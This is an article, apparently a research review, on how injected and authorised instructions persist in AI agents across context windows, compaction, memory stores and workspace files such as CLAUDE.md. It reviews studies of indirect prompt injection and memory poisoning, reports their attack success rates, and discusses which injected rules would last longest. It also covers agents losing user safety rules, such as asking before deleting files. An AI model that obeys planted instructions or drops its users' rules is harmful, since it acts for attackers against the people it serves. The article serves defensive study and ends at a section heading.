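# How long injected behavioural changes persist in AI agents with memory and long contexts

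## Where an instruction can live in an agent, and what it means for it to persist

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it read outside content and take actions such as searching the web, editing files or sending email. Some of the text an agent reads contains instructions. For example, a user may ask it never to touch a certain folder, or a web page may contain text, hidden from the user, that tells any AI system reading it to favour a certain product. A standing rule is an instruction meant to govern the agent's later behaviour as well as its next step. The rule is authorised if it was set by someone entitled to do so, such as the user or the operator (the business that deploys the agent), and unauthorised otherwise. How long either kind of rule affects behaviour depends heavily on where its text ends up.

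### The agent loop

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any information about the current task has to be in the text it receives. The harness is the software that assembles this text, runs the tools, and manages context and memory. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt and sends it to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user. Everything from the user's input to the agent's reply is one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls. When the user writes again, the harness sends the entire history back to the model with the new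 message at the end.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, which saves computation. So the model receives a sentence from a web page that the agent opened early on again, word for word, at every later step, even without a memory system. The prompt also keeps growing towards the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

A Codex prompt contains system text, tool definitions, instructions gathered from the user's files, the user's messages and the accumulated tool results. Agents with a memory system also add entries retrieved from it. Each item has a role label (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority), but the model receives the labels and contents as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts this with a database, where the engine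 can keep commands separate from data, whereas a model only predicts the next token. In the NCSC's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV asking for approval, and the model scoring the CVs acts on it.

An indirect prompt injection is an instruction planted in content that the agent reads while doing something else, whereas in a direct prompt injection the attacker types the instruction into the system as a user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake (2023) introduced the indirect kind and argued that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions".

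### Four places where text survives

The most obvious place for an instruction to live is the agent's current context. A session is one run of an agent with its own context, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each session begins with a fresh context window. Text that exists only in the context therefore disappears when the session ends, and may disappear sooner. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, states that ChatGPT cuts the history of long conversations down to the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know which parts the model can still see.

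When the context window fills up, Codex and Claude Code use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. If the summary includes an instruction from a page, often in new wording, the instruction remains in the context after the page is removed, until a later compaction drops it or the session ends.

Persistent memory is stored text that an agent can use in later sessions. Memory poisoning means adding false or unauthorised content to it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which the model calls a memory tool from systems in which a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Products differ in when they delete entries. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a retention period, but the notes it writes for itself stay until the user or the model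 edits or deletes them. Copilot Memory, the store behind GitHub's coding assistant, by default deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days. The timer may restart whenever Copilot validates an entry and uses it, so the entries that affect behaviour most often are the least likely to expire.

The remaining place is workspace files, which are plain-text files of instructions, typically named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in a project folder. The harness loads some of them at the start of every session. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these from files that an auto-loaded file only mentions, which reach the model only if it opens them. A line in either type of file lasts until somebody removes it, and users commonly copy whole files from public repositories, along with every instruction in them.

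The terms for attacks overlap because they describe different things. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, point out that "direct" and "indirect" describe how an instruction arrives, whereas "memory poisoning" describes what it corrupts. One planted sentence can therefore be both an indirect injection and a case of memory poisoning. To explain how attacks differ in lifespan, Xie and colleagues and Gadgil and colleagues both borrow a comparison from web security. In reflected cross-site scripting, hostile code acts only on the visit that delivers it, while in stored cross-site scripting, the code stays in the site's own data and acts on later visitors, possibly long after the attacker has left.

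### Supplying information and setting rules

Agents need to read web pages and files to do their work, so developers try to let these sources supply information without giving them the authority to set rules. For example, an agent should be able to use a train's departure time from a railway's website without obeying an instruction there to buy all future tickets through a particular seller.

The *Model Spec* ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instruction in them "as information rather than instructions to follow". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) makes a similar distinction, and calls the parties whose instructions count "principals" (Anthropic, operators and users). If a user shares an email that contains instructions,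 Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them.

Users and developers can give outside text authority, which makes it harder to tell which text an agent should follow. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature presumably wants it to follow the project's AGENTS.md. Users and developers can also limit that authority to certain matters. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a shop's assistant to use a customer's saved preferences only for style. The preferences include requests for a polite sign-off and for any shipping discount the customer wants. The assistant should include the sign-off but refuse free shipping.

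Models learn this ranking in training. OpenAI reports that training models to prioritise instructions by trust level makes them more resistant to injections in tool outputs, though a trained tendency can still fail on any given occasion.

Storage makes it harder for the model to rank instructions, because the ranking depends on knowing where a piece of text came from. Codex places the instructions it gathers from the user's files in a message labelled "user", and Claude Code also delivers CLAUDE.md as a user message. If a line from a web page gets into one of these files, it comes back in the next session under the user's name. The model then lacks the line's provenance, a record of where it came from and how it has changed. The attacks that Gadgil and colleagues tested exploit the agent's trust in these files, which it treats as if the user had written them. However, they found that untrusted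 content rarely induced Claude Code or Codex to overwrite their own instruction files.

The distinction between information and instructions is also imperfect. A fabricated note that the user prefers a certain brand is worded as information, yet it steers every later shopping request much as a rule would. A model that refuses to follow instructions in its notes can therefore still be misled by false information in them. When Xie and colleagues planted different kinds of content in agents' stored state, false facts achieved the attacker's aim in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for content meant to change the agent's actions and 6.8% for content meant to change its preferences between options.

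### From storage to action

For a rule from one session to change behaviour in a later one, it must still be present after the memory write or compaction (retention), the system must put it back in front of the model (retrieval), and the model must act on it (adoption). The probability of an effect is the product:

$$P(\text{effect}) = P(\text{retained}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{retained}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

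Suppose the three values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.25. Of 1,000 planted rules, 900 stay in the store, 540 of those come back in the later session, and the model acts on 135. The overall probability is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.135.

Xie and colleagues measured the same chain. They gave an agent a hostile input in one session, ended that session, threw away the conversation while keeping the stored state, and then opened a new session with an innocent request. These are their results for five models in an online-shopping setting:

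| Model | Written to storage | Brought back, if written | Acted on, if brought back | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 50.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 93.7% | 77.4% | 62.1% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.5% | 98.7% | 68.8% | 66.2% |

The end-to-end attack success rates for GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B are within a few points of each other, but for different reasons. GLM-5.1 usually did not store the injected content, which left nothing to clean up. Llama-3.1-8B stored almost all of it but mostly failed to act on it, so its memory is full of rules that a different model might follow. If the owner kept that memory and switched to a model with GLM-5.1's adoption rate, the end-to-end rate would be about 72%, all else being equal.

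*MemSecBench* (2026), which covers 24 combinations of memory system, harness and model, finds that adoption is the main obstacle. Of all cases, 84.2% passed the second of its two write checks, 76.1% also passed recall, and 53.7% also reached adoption. As shares of the cases that passed the previous stage, which the formula uses, these figures give roughly 90% for retrieval and 71% for adoption. GLM-5.1's figures are a reason not to assume that adoption is the main obstacle in general.

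Multiplying published stage rates gives the exact rate for the whole chain only when each rate is measured on the cases that survived the previous stage. Even then, averages can mislead. Xie and colleagues' averages over all models and settings (77.4%, 86.3% and 64.6%) multiply to about 43%, but the average they report for the whole chain is 41.9%, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. Pulipaka and colleagues tested the later stages on a common sample of 400 attack goals, regardless of how many injections had succeeded against each model, because some successes were too rare to learn much about the later stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stored the planted memory only 15 times on one part of the test. The resulting stage rates describe different populations, and the paper reports the combined rates separately.

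Where an instruction is stored mainly affects the retrieval term. In Xie and colleagues' tests, state was retrieved 100% of the time when the harness always loaded it and about half the time when the agent had to look it up. If retrieval were guaranteed, the illustrative figure of 0.135 would rise to 0.225.

None of these figures is a duration. A single attack success rate describes one later session, and the same rate fits both a rule that vanishes the next day and one that stays for a year. Take the 0.135 again. If the entry disappears after that session, 13.5% is the total chance of any effect. If a retained entry is never deleted, and each session is an independent draw with the same retrieval and adoption rates, the chance that the rule acts at least once in ten sessions is 0.9 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰), or about 72%. (Independence is generous, since a model that ignores a rule once may well ignore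 it every time.)

Measuring how long an injected instruction lasts requires repeated tests. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) retests the attack after as many as five harmless tasks and finds no general, steady decline in its success. Gadgil and colleagues report both how often the agent performs the attacker's action and how often the planted text is still in the memory files at the end of a trial. The first rate can be low even when the second is high.

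A rule can also outlast its original entry if the agent copies it into new or rewritten entries, which is called propagation. *MemoryDojo* (2026) classifies each later session that retrieves poisoned content by whether the content came from only the original entries, only other entries, or both. If other entries carry the content, deleting the original does not end the effect.

### Three clocks and two failures

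Researchers measure persistence in turns for a rule in the current context, in compactions for a rule that has to survive summarisation, and in sessions for a rule in a memory store or workspace file. These units can't be converted into one another, because one turn may involve a single tool call or several hundred, and a short session may end before any compaction happens. Calendar time matters only where a system deletes by date, as Copilot Memory does.

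Agents can keep unauthorised instructions and lose authorised ones. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes agents that store an instruction from an outside source as if it were a user preference, and still obey it in a new session when the page it came from is no longer there. Claude Code rereads the main CLAUDE.md file from disk after each compaction, but Anthropic warns that an instruction the user gave only in conversation may be lost. Claude Code also loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its memory index at the start of a conversation, whichever comes first, so a rule below that cutoff is still on disk but not in the model's context.

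A hostile line in a copied CLAUDE.md can outlast an authorised rule that a user types into the chat, such as "ask me before deleting anything", because the file is one of the most durable places for an instruction and the chat is one of the least. Keeping more text would help both instructions persist, unless the system also tracks who set each one.

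## How instructions fade or hold as a conversation grows

An instruction can lose its effect while its text is still in the context window. A user may type "ask me before deleting anything" at the start of a session, and 200 steps later the agent may delete a file without asking. Until the first compaction, retention and retrieval of the rule are certain, so only adoption (whether the model acts on it) can change. Researchers usually explain a fall in adoption by saying that new text draws the model's attention away from older text. This accounts for some of what they have measured, but how well a rule holds also depends on what it requires, the model, and the kind of text that follows it.

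### Attention to the opening prompt

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, writes one token at a time. For each new token, many units called attention heads work in parallel, each assigning weights to all the earlier tokens. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Within each head the weights add up to 1, so a longer context leaves less weight for the average token. If a head spread its weights evenly, a prompt of $P$ tokens followed by $t$ further tokens would receive a share of $P/(P+t)$. For a 100-token prompt, that is 10% after 900 further tokens and 1% after 9,900.

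Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether chatbots keep following their system prompt, the text at the start of a conversation that sets their behaviour. Two copies of the same model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. To score a round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's latest message with a test question, and a short program rated the answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be French. The test question did not stay in the conversation, so it could not influence later rounds.

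On average across 200 conversations between two copies of the same model, LLaMA2-chat-70B, a 2023 model from Meta, drifted significantly from its system prompt within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The tested copy also began to behave as the other copy's system prompt required, although it had seen only replies written under that prompt. A model can therefore pick up a behaviour from text that follows a rule without seeing the rule itself.

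To find a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the total attention weight on the system prompt ($\pi$). It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies, when the other speaker's message came in. If attention had been spread evenly over the text, the weight would have declined smoothly regardless of who was speaking. They explain the drops with a theorem about a simplified transformer, in which the model's own output stays close to the directions that the prompt already occupies in the space of internal representations, while another speaker's text adds new directions. In an agent, web pages and tool results would presumably have the same effect as another speaker's text, but Li and colleagues tested only conversation. Their evidence that attention causes the drift is also limited. The published plot covers one attention head in a smaller model than the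 one whose drift they scored, and they acknowledge that it shows only that attention to the prompt and adherence to it decline together.

Their remedy, split-softmax, gives the system prompt more weight at every step. It replaces the prompt's share $\pi$ with

$$\pi' = \pi^{k}, \qquad 0 \le k \le 1,$$

and scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the total is still 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. With $k = 1$, nothing changes. Because forcing attention onto the prompt can make a model worse at other things, Li and colleagues compared remedies at equal losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Split-softmax did as well as or better than repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Broken down by round, it worked better early in the conversation, and repetition worked better late, at the price of filling up the context. Split-softmax also needs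 access to the model's attention weights, so a developer who reaches a model only through a company's interface can repeat the prompt but cannot use split-softmax.

### What the no-hair theorem proves

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, made the attention argument precise. The name comes from physics, where a black hole keeps only a few properties of the matter that formed it. Two different prompts normally lead a model to produce different texts, so a later difference inside the model could come from either the prompt or the text produced since. Xiang separated these two causes by putting the same continuation after both prompts. Any remaining difference in the model's hidden state (the numbers it computes at the current position) must then come from the prompt.

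The theorem puts a ceiling on that difference, $\delta$, after $t$ tokens of shared text:

$$\delta(t) \le C \, \frac{P\,(L + \ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

Here $P$ is the length of the longer prompt, $L$ is the number of layers and $C$ is a constant that depends on the model. In the proof, the prompt influences the current token by two routes. The direct route is attention to the prompt itself, whose share of the visible tokens shrinks roughly as $1/t$. The other route, which Xiang calls relay, is attention to later tokens that have already absorbed some information from the prompt. Relay slows the decline, but each layer after the first adds at most one factor of $\ln t$, which grows far more slowly than $t$. The difference therefore approaches zero as the text grows, whatever the value of $C$.

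The theorem holds for fixed-depth transformers that normalise their values before each block, as most current ones do, and whose attention scores are bounded. The values entering the normalisation must also stay away from zero. Xiang checked this on the sequences in the experiments but did not prove it in general. The theorem does not cover sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens, or methods that sharpen attention as the context grows.

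The dilution step of the proof applies to any fixed set of tokens, anywhere in the context. The limit on the system prompt therefore also applies to a sentence from a web page that the agent read at step 40, with the count starting from the tokens that came before it.

The theorem shows that forgetting must eventually happen in these networks, but it doesn't show when, and its ceiling is too high to be useful at realistic lengths. The ceiling has an effect only when $t$ is much larger than $Pe^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. Xiang measured a typical gap of 17 to 18 in the early layers of Pythia-160m, a small research model, which makes $e^{\Delta}$ more than ten million. For a 30-token prompt, the text would have to be well over 300 million tokens long, but Pythia's context window holds only 2,048.

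The measurements are more informative about ordinary lengths. Xiang followed pairs of prompts from public text collections with passages from Wikipedia and found that the difference fell roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. Beyond the first layers of trained models, $\alpha$ was about 0.55 to 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference falls to a quarter of its size each time the text grows tenfold, and to about 8% between token 16 and token 1,024. The difference between two unrelated sentences started larger than the difference between two sentences that varied by one word, but it shrank at the same proportional rate. The difference faded more slowly in untrained networks, with $\alpha$ of about 0.2 to 0.5, because relay carried most of the late influence and training suppresses relay.

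Xiang then boosted the prompt's attention scores just enough to cancel the dilution. This lowered $\alpha$ from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m. As a control, an equally strong boost to a different stretch of text lowered it only to 0.53. This is better evidence for the attention explanation than the parallel declines reported in 2024, at least for the internal representations of small models.

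A prompt can keep influencing the output after its trace in the hidden state has faded, because the model continues from text the prompt has already shaped. When Xiang let the models write freely, a simple classifier that saw only a short window of the output could no longer tell which of two prompts had produced it if they differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre. It could still tell prompts in different languages apart after 512 tokens, with 81% to 84% accuracy where guessing gives 50%. A French prompt makes the first words likely to be French, and the model then tends to continue in French. The test used only three scenes per model, and some of the texts did switch language.

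The tests with actual instructions used Qwen2.5, a family of small models from Alibaba. The 1.5-billion-parameter version was told to answer only in French, then asked in English to write a story one chapter at a time. Over eight turns, the French share of its replies fell from 90% in the first turn to between 81% and 87% later, and 78% of the 32 conversations stayed in French throughout. Boosting the model's attention to the system prompt raised that last figure to between 84% and 91%, but with so few conversations, the increase could be due to chance. A boost that grew with the length of the text did no better than a constant one. In a test with one long reply, the boost also made the model talk about its own instruction more often. It did so in the second half of 19% of outputs without the boost and 56% to 69% with it.

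The internal trace of a prompt can shrink by more than 90% while the model still mostly follows the prompt. The power law describes hidden states in small models, most of which were trained only to continue text. Xiang leaves open whether the trace fades at the same rate in models trained on dialogue.

### Prohibitions and requirements

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) measured compliance with rules that forbid something separately from compliance with rules that require something. In each trial, an agent investigated a simulated failure in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to open a policy file and acknowledge the eight formatting rules inside. The user then sent generic requests to continue and, at a turn between 5 and 25, asked for a detailed report on the incident. A program checked the report against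 all eight rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on 12 models, usually 30 for each combination of model, length and condition. Results for individual rules were recorded for only four models.

One of these, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke none of the rules in this basic condition. The table shows the share of trials in which the other three complied at turns 5 and 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
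|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a status label | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 37% to 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% to 100% | 47% to 33% | 43% to 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% to 20% | 60% to 10% | 77% to 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% to 53% | 100% to 93% | 100% to 100% |
| No headers | 100% to 87% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
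| No first person | 100% to 97% | 100% to 93% | 100% to 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 100% to 97% |

In the clearest case, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the ban on bullet points fell at every step, from 73% to 20%, while it included the incident number every time. A report could therefore pass a check for the incident number and still break the ban. Gamage warns that an operator who monitors only the visible markers would see nothing wrong.

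However, the study's title overstates the results in its table. Compliance fell by 45 points or more in three of the fifteen combinations of prohibition and model, and by 14 points or less in the other twelve. Qwen 3.5 broke the audit-tag requirement in more than half of the trials at every length, and Nemotron followed all three requirements more often at turn 25 than at turn 5. The ban on bullet points may simply be the rule that conflicts most with how these models tend to write long reports. Gamage tried to rule this out by pairing the ban with a requirement meant to be equally hard, including the incident number, but copying a fixed string into a report is arguably much easier than restructuring one.

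Results varied widely among the other eight models, for which Gamage measured the share of trials where a model broke at least one of the eight rules. Between turn 5 and turn 25, that share rose from 23% to 70% for Claude 3 Haiku and from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B. For GPT-4.1 it fell from 10% to 3%, with no steady trend in between. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every length.

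Gamage attributes the decay to diluted attention, and a second condition in the experiment allows a rough check of this. In that condition, the harness added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, which made the context at turn 5 almost five times as long. If length caused the decay, the extra text should have lowered compliance at every turn. It lowered Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73% to 50% at turn 5. From turn 10 on, however, compliance was equal or slightly higher with the extra text than without it, and it ended at 20% in both conditions. A further control, with filler descriptions of similar length, suggested that the content of the tool descriptions mattered more than their length, but Gamage ran it on only two models, neither of them among those with rule-by-rule results.

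The model may instead be imitating its own earlier replies, an explanation that Gamage discusses and cannot exclude. Each reply that begins with the status label gives the model an example to copy, and so does each reply that breaks the rule against bullet points. Using a required phrase would then make the model more likely to use it again, and breaking a prohibition once would make it more likely to do so again. This explanation fits the spread of behaviour between the two chatbots in 2024 and the survival of French in Xiang's free-running texts, but it does not fit every rule in the table. The bullet-point rule in the policy file also told the agent to use numbered lists, which are as visible an example to copy as the status label. Testing the model with a long history of perfect compliance would separate the two explanations, but Gamage leaves that to future work.

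If the imitation account is right, injected instructions that put something into every reply, such as a link or a product name, would last longest, because each reply adds another example for the agent to imitate. An injected ban, such as one on mentioning a competitor, would be supported only by its original text. An instruction triggered by a particular event, such as a request about payments, would produce no examples until that event occurred. Gamage tested none of these. The experiment used harmless rules that the user had told the agent to acknowledge, although they reached the agent through a file it opened, which is also a common route for injections.

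Decay would be more worrying in authorised rules, because many of the rules that protect users are prohibitions, such as never revealing a password or never sending data outside the company. It is unknown whether these decay as the ban on bullet points did. Models are trained not to reveal secrets but are not trained to avoid bullet points, so results from formatting rules may well overstate the problem.

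### Facts, preferences, instructions and personas

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted unauthorised content deliberately and checked whether it was still at work later. The content was of four kinds: a false fact (that the capital of France is Lyon), a preference (always recommend Python), an instruction that overrides the agent's rules on safety or formatting, and a persona, meaning a style or a sign-off. Unrelated turns followed, and Wang tested the model at intervals up to turn 10. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model small enough to run on a single graphics card:

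| Planted content | At once | After 10 turns | 95% interval after 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0% | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| Preference | 100% | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Persona | 90% | 10% | 2% to 40% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so the intervals are wide. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 72%, so a moderate decline in the preference or the instruction could have gone unnoticed. The persona's fall from nine runs to one is too large to attribute to chance.

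Wang describes the false fact as "self-corrected", though the model rejected it from the start rather than gradually dropping it. Two versions of Qwen2.5-coder, a programming model, accepted the false fact and kept it in a 20-turn test with five runs per kind of content. Wang therefore treats the rejection of false facts as a property of particular models. The proposed reason is that a model can check a claim about France against what it learned in training, but has nothing to check a preference against. Invented facts about the user would then be closer to preferences than to the Lyon example, since the model could not check them against its training either, but Wang did not test any.

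The method used to detect compliance also affects how long a change appears to persist. A program that searched for the word "Lyon" counted "the capital is not Lyon but Paris" as a success for the attacker. On false facts, this keyword method wrongly flagged 83% of the responses that a separate language model, used as a judge, classified as clean. Wang used the judge for the results above. A study that relied only on keywords could report that a planted fact was permanent even if the model contradicted it every time.

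The persona result fits poorly with the view that requirements last. The sign-off was a requirement, and each reply that included it added another example to the conversation, yet it almost disappeared within ten turns. In Gamage's experiment, the rule about ending each reply with a tag was also the least reliable of the three requirements. Phrases at the end of a reply may be easier to lose than those at the beginning, or a model may drop a decorative habit once the subject changes, but neither study was designed to test these explanations.

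Wang limits the claims about persistence to the conditions tested, which were ten turns with sampling randomness switched off. Ten turns is short for an agent, which can make ten tool calls in a single turn. The paper also withdraws half-life figures that earlier versions gave when comparing defences, because they could not be recovered from the released data.

A separate question is how late in a task an injection can take hold. Rashidi (2026) tested this in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* by varying which tool result contained the injected text across 20 scenarios. A GPT-4o-mini agent carried out the attacker's action in 60% of trials when the text was in the first result and in none when it was in the fourth. From the second result on, most failed injections failed because the agent finished its task before reaching the text, so the decline doesn't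 measure how quickly an instruction fades.

### Drift in real coding sessions

The experiments so far used scripted conversations of at most 25 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions, with up to 2,484 user turns each. They measured persona drift, a change in the manner that a model learned in training, rather than whether the model kept following a particular rule. For example, a model asked for its favourite programming language in a fresh chat may answer that it has no preferences, but after a long debugging session it may simply choose Python.

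To measure this without disturbing the session, they copied the context at a chosen point, asked the question in the copy and then discarded the copy. Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully in the manner of an assistant). For comparison, they asked the same question after a filler context of meaningless text with the same number of characters and pattern of turns. The drift gap is the score after the filler minus the score after the real session. If length alone changed the model's manner, both scores would fall equally and the gap would be zero.

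Ding and colleagues gave 23 models the same Claude Code session, with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of them. Among the models tested at all twelve points of the session, it ranged from −0.15, a slight change in the opposite direction, to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.1 showed almost no drift. Claude had written the agent's side of the transcript, so part of the drift in other companies' models may be imitation of Claude's style.

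Across all 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first measuring point, a tenth of the way through, and then narrowed slightly. Near the start of one session examined more closely, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps. Shuffled passages from real sessions, and sessions from unrelated projects, shifted the model's manner about as much as the session's own history did. The shift therefore seems to come more from having real coding work in the context than from the amount or particular content of that work. This is hard to reconcile with a pure dilution account, in which 2,000 turns should cause a larger shift than 200.

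Compaction did not restore the original manner either. Across 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03 points, within the 0.08-point margin that Ding and colleagues had decided in advance to count as no change. A summary can omit a specific rule, but the model's manner evidently does not depend on having the full transcript in context.

The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. When Ding and colleagues used judges from five model families, the average gaps differed even in sign, and the pooled result was about 1% of the scale. The judges agreed, however, on which models drifted more. Counts of features such as hedging phrases, which need no judge, also showed the change. An extension in September 2026 found a large gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, almost none for GPT-6 and an intermediate gap for Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models do not consistently drift less.

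Ding and colleagues reversed the drift with what they call an anchor, an exchange of about 78 tokens inserted once after the session's history. In it, the user reminds the model that it is an AI without personal preferences and shows it an example of the desired output format, and the model's scripted replies acknowledge both. One anchor brought scores close to the maximum on nearly all the models tested, and the researchers detected no decay in its effect over the stretches of conversation they examined.

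The anchor raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points for four kinds of strict output format that its example did not cover. A placebo exchange with the same structure but no mention of the model's persona did just as well. Models that had hardly drifted also rose to the maximum score, as did models that received a plain restatement of the instructions. Ding and colleagues conclude that the anchor works as a general reset of the model's manner. For format rules, the benefit seems to come from having a short, orderly exchange near the end of the context, regardless of what it says about identity.

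An attacker might exploit the same property, since a short, recent text can outweigh thousands of steps of history. But the anchor had two advantages over text on a web page: it came as a message from the user, and the conversation showed the model agreeing to it. The study did not test anchor-like text inside a tool result. The result suggests that restating a rule near the end of the context is a promising way for an agent's owner to revive it, and possibly to override an unwanted rule.

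### Whether one decay curve fits

A half-life, the time in which compliance falls by half, summarises the results for the ban on bullet points in Gamage's data surprisingly well. An exponential curve through Mistral's first and last figures has a half-life of about 11 turns and passes within 7 points of the four measurements in between. For Qwen 3.5, the half-life is just under 8 turns and the curve stays within 5 points.

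The same method of estimating a half-life fails elsewhere in the experiment. Nemotron's compliance with the ban rose and fell, going from 77% to 43%, 60%, 50% and then 63%. The curve for Mistral's ban on code blocks gives a half-life of about 22 turns, but it predicts 62% compliance at turn 20, where the measured figure was 80%. Compliance with most of the other rules hardly changed, so any half-life for them would be an extrapolation far beyond turn 25. The figures also come from separate trials that ended at different turns, so they do not show how compliance develops within any one conversation.

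A half-life describes the other results even less well. The preference in Wang's test was at 100% at both ends, so the test sets no upper limit on how long it might last. The model never accepted the false fact, so there was no effect to decay. The drift in coding sessions is closer to an early step than to a gradual change. The retests in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* showed no general decline either.

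Xiang's power law is the best candidate for a general result, since it appeared in two families of models and for very different kinds of prompts. But it describes the trace of a prompt in the hidden state, and behaviour can change in a completely different way. Suppose, for illustration, that a model follows a rule as long as the rule's influence exceeds the strength of the model's opposing habit, and that the influence falls as $t^{-0.6}$. The model would then comply fully up to some length and not at all beyond it. If the habit were half as strong, the rule would last $2^{1/0.6}$, or about 3.2, times as long, and if it were a tenth as strong, about 46 times as long. A ban on bullet points could therefore fail within a few turns while a ban on the word "however" lasted longer than every experiment described here, even if the influence of both fell at the same rate. If following the rule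 leaves examples in the text, the influence need not fall at all.

This evidence does not justify a general decay curve for either authorised or unauthorised rules. A study can properly report only how well a particular model complies with a particular rule at several stated lengths, with a stated kind of text in between. For rules that matter, an owner should not assume that an authorised rule will hold through a long session just because its text is still in the context, or that an injected one will fade because the conversation has moved on.

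## What compaction drops and what it carries forward

Compaction barely changes the manner a model has drifted into, but it can immediately end a specific rule's influence by removing the rule's text from the context. It shrinks tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, so most sentences of the old context disappear. The summariser, often the same model that runs the agent, selects what to keep, and its instructions are mainly about finishing the task. It may therefore drop a user's standing rule that seems unimportant to the task and keep a line from a hostile web page that looks like the next step.

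### How a harness compacts a context

The harness counts the tokens in the context and starts a compaction at a threshold. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition as

$$\ell(H) \ge \alpha\, L_{\max}$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the conversation history, $L_{\max}$ is the size of the context window and $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. With a window of 128,000 tokens and $\alpha = 0.8$, compaction starts at about 102,000 tokens. Some developers start it at only 5,000 to 20,000 tokens, according to Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*.

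The harness then sends the history to the summariser with a prompt for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt for developers calls for anything that would help continue the task, such as its state and next steps, and doesn't mention rules. The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, has a separate heading for constraints and preferences. Codex's prompt lists "constraints, or user preferences" among several things to include, as reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026).

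Next, the harness replaces the older part of the history with the summary. In *CompactionRL* (2026), a method for training agents to work across compactions, the summariser receives the original task again, which helps preserve any rule in that first request. The latest tool results stay in the context word for word, so an instruction on a page the agent has just opened remains there without passing through the summariser.

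The length of a summary hardly depends on the length of the history. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the originals and about as long as summaries of 10,000-token histories.

Many harnesses leave the system message in place during compaction, and the summary usually returns as a user message. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, all of which inserted the summary this way. Codex also keeps some of the user's messages and introduces the summary as the work of another language model. But within the summary, text from the user, tools and web pages has the same role label.

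A rule can also survive in a damaged form. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes rules that vanish, rules that weaken and rules that end up applying to the wrong thing. For example, "delete artifacts only if verification Z succeeds" might become "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which permits deletions the original forbade.

### How often authorised rules disappear

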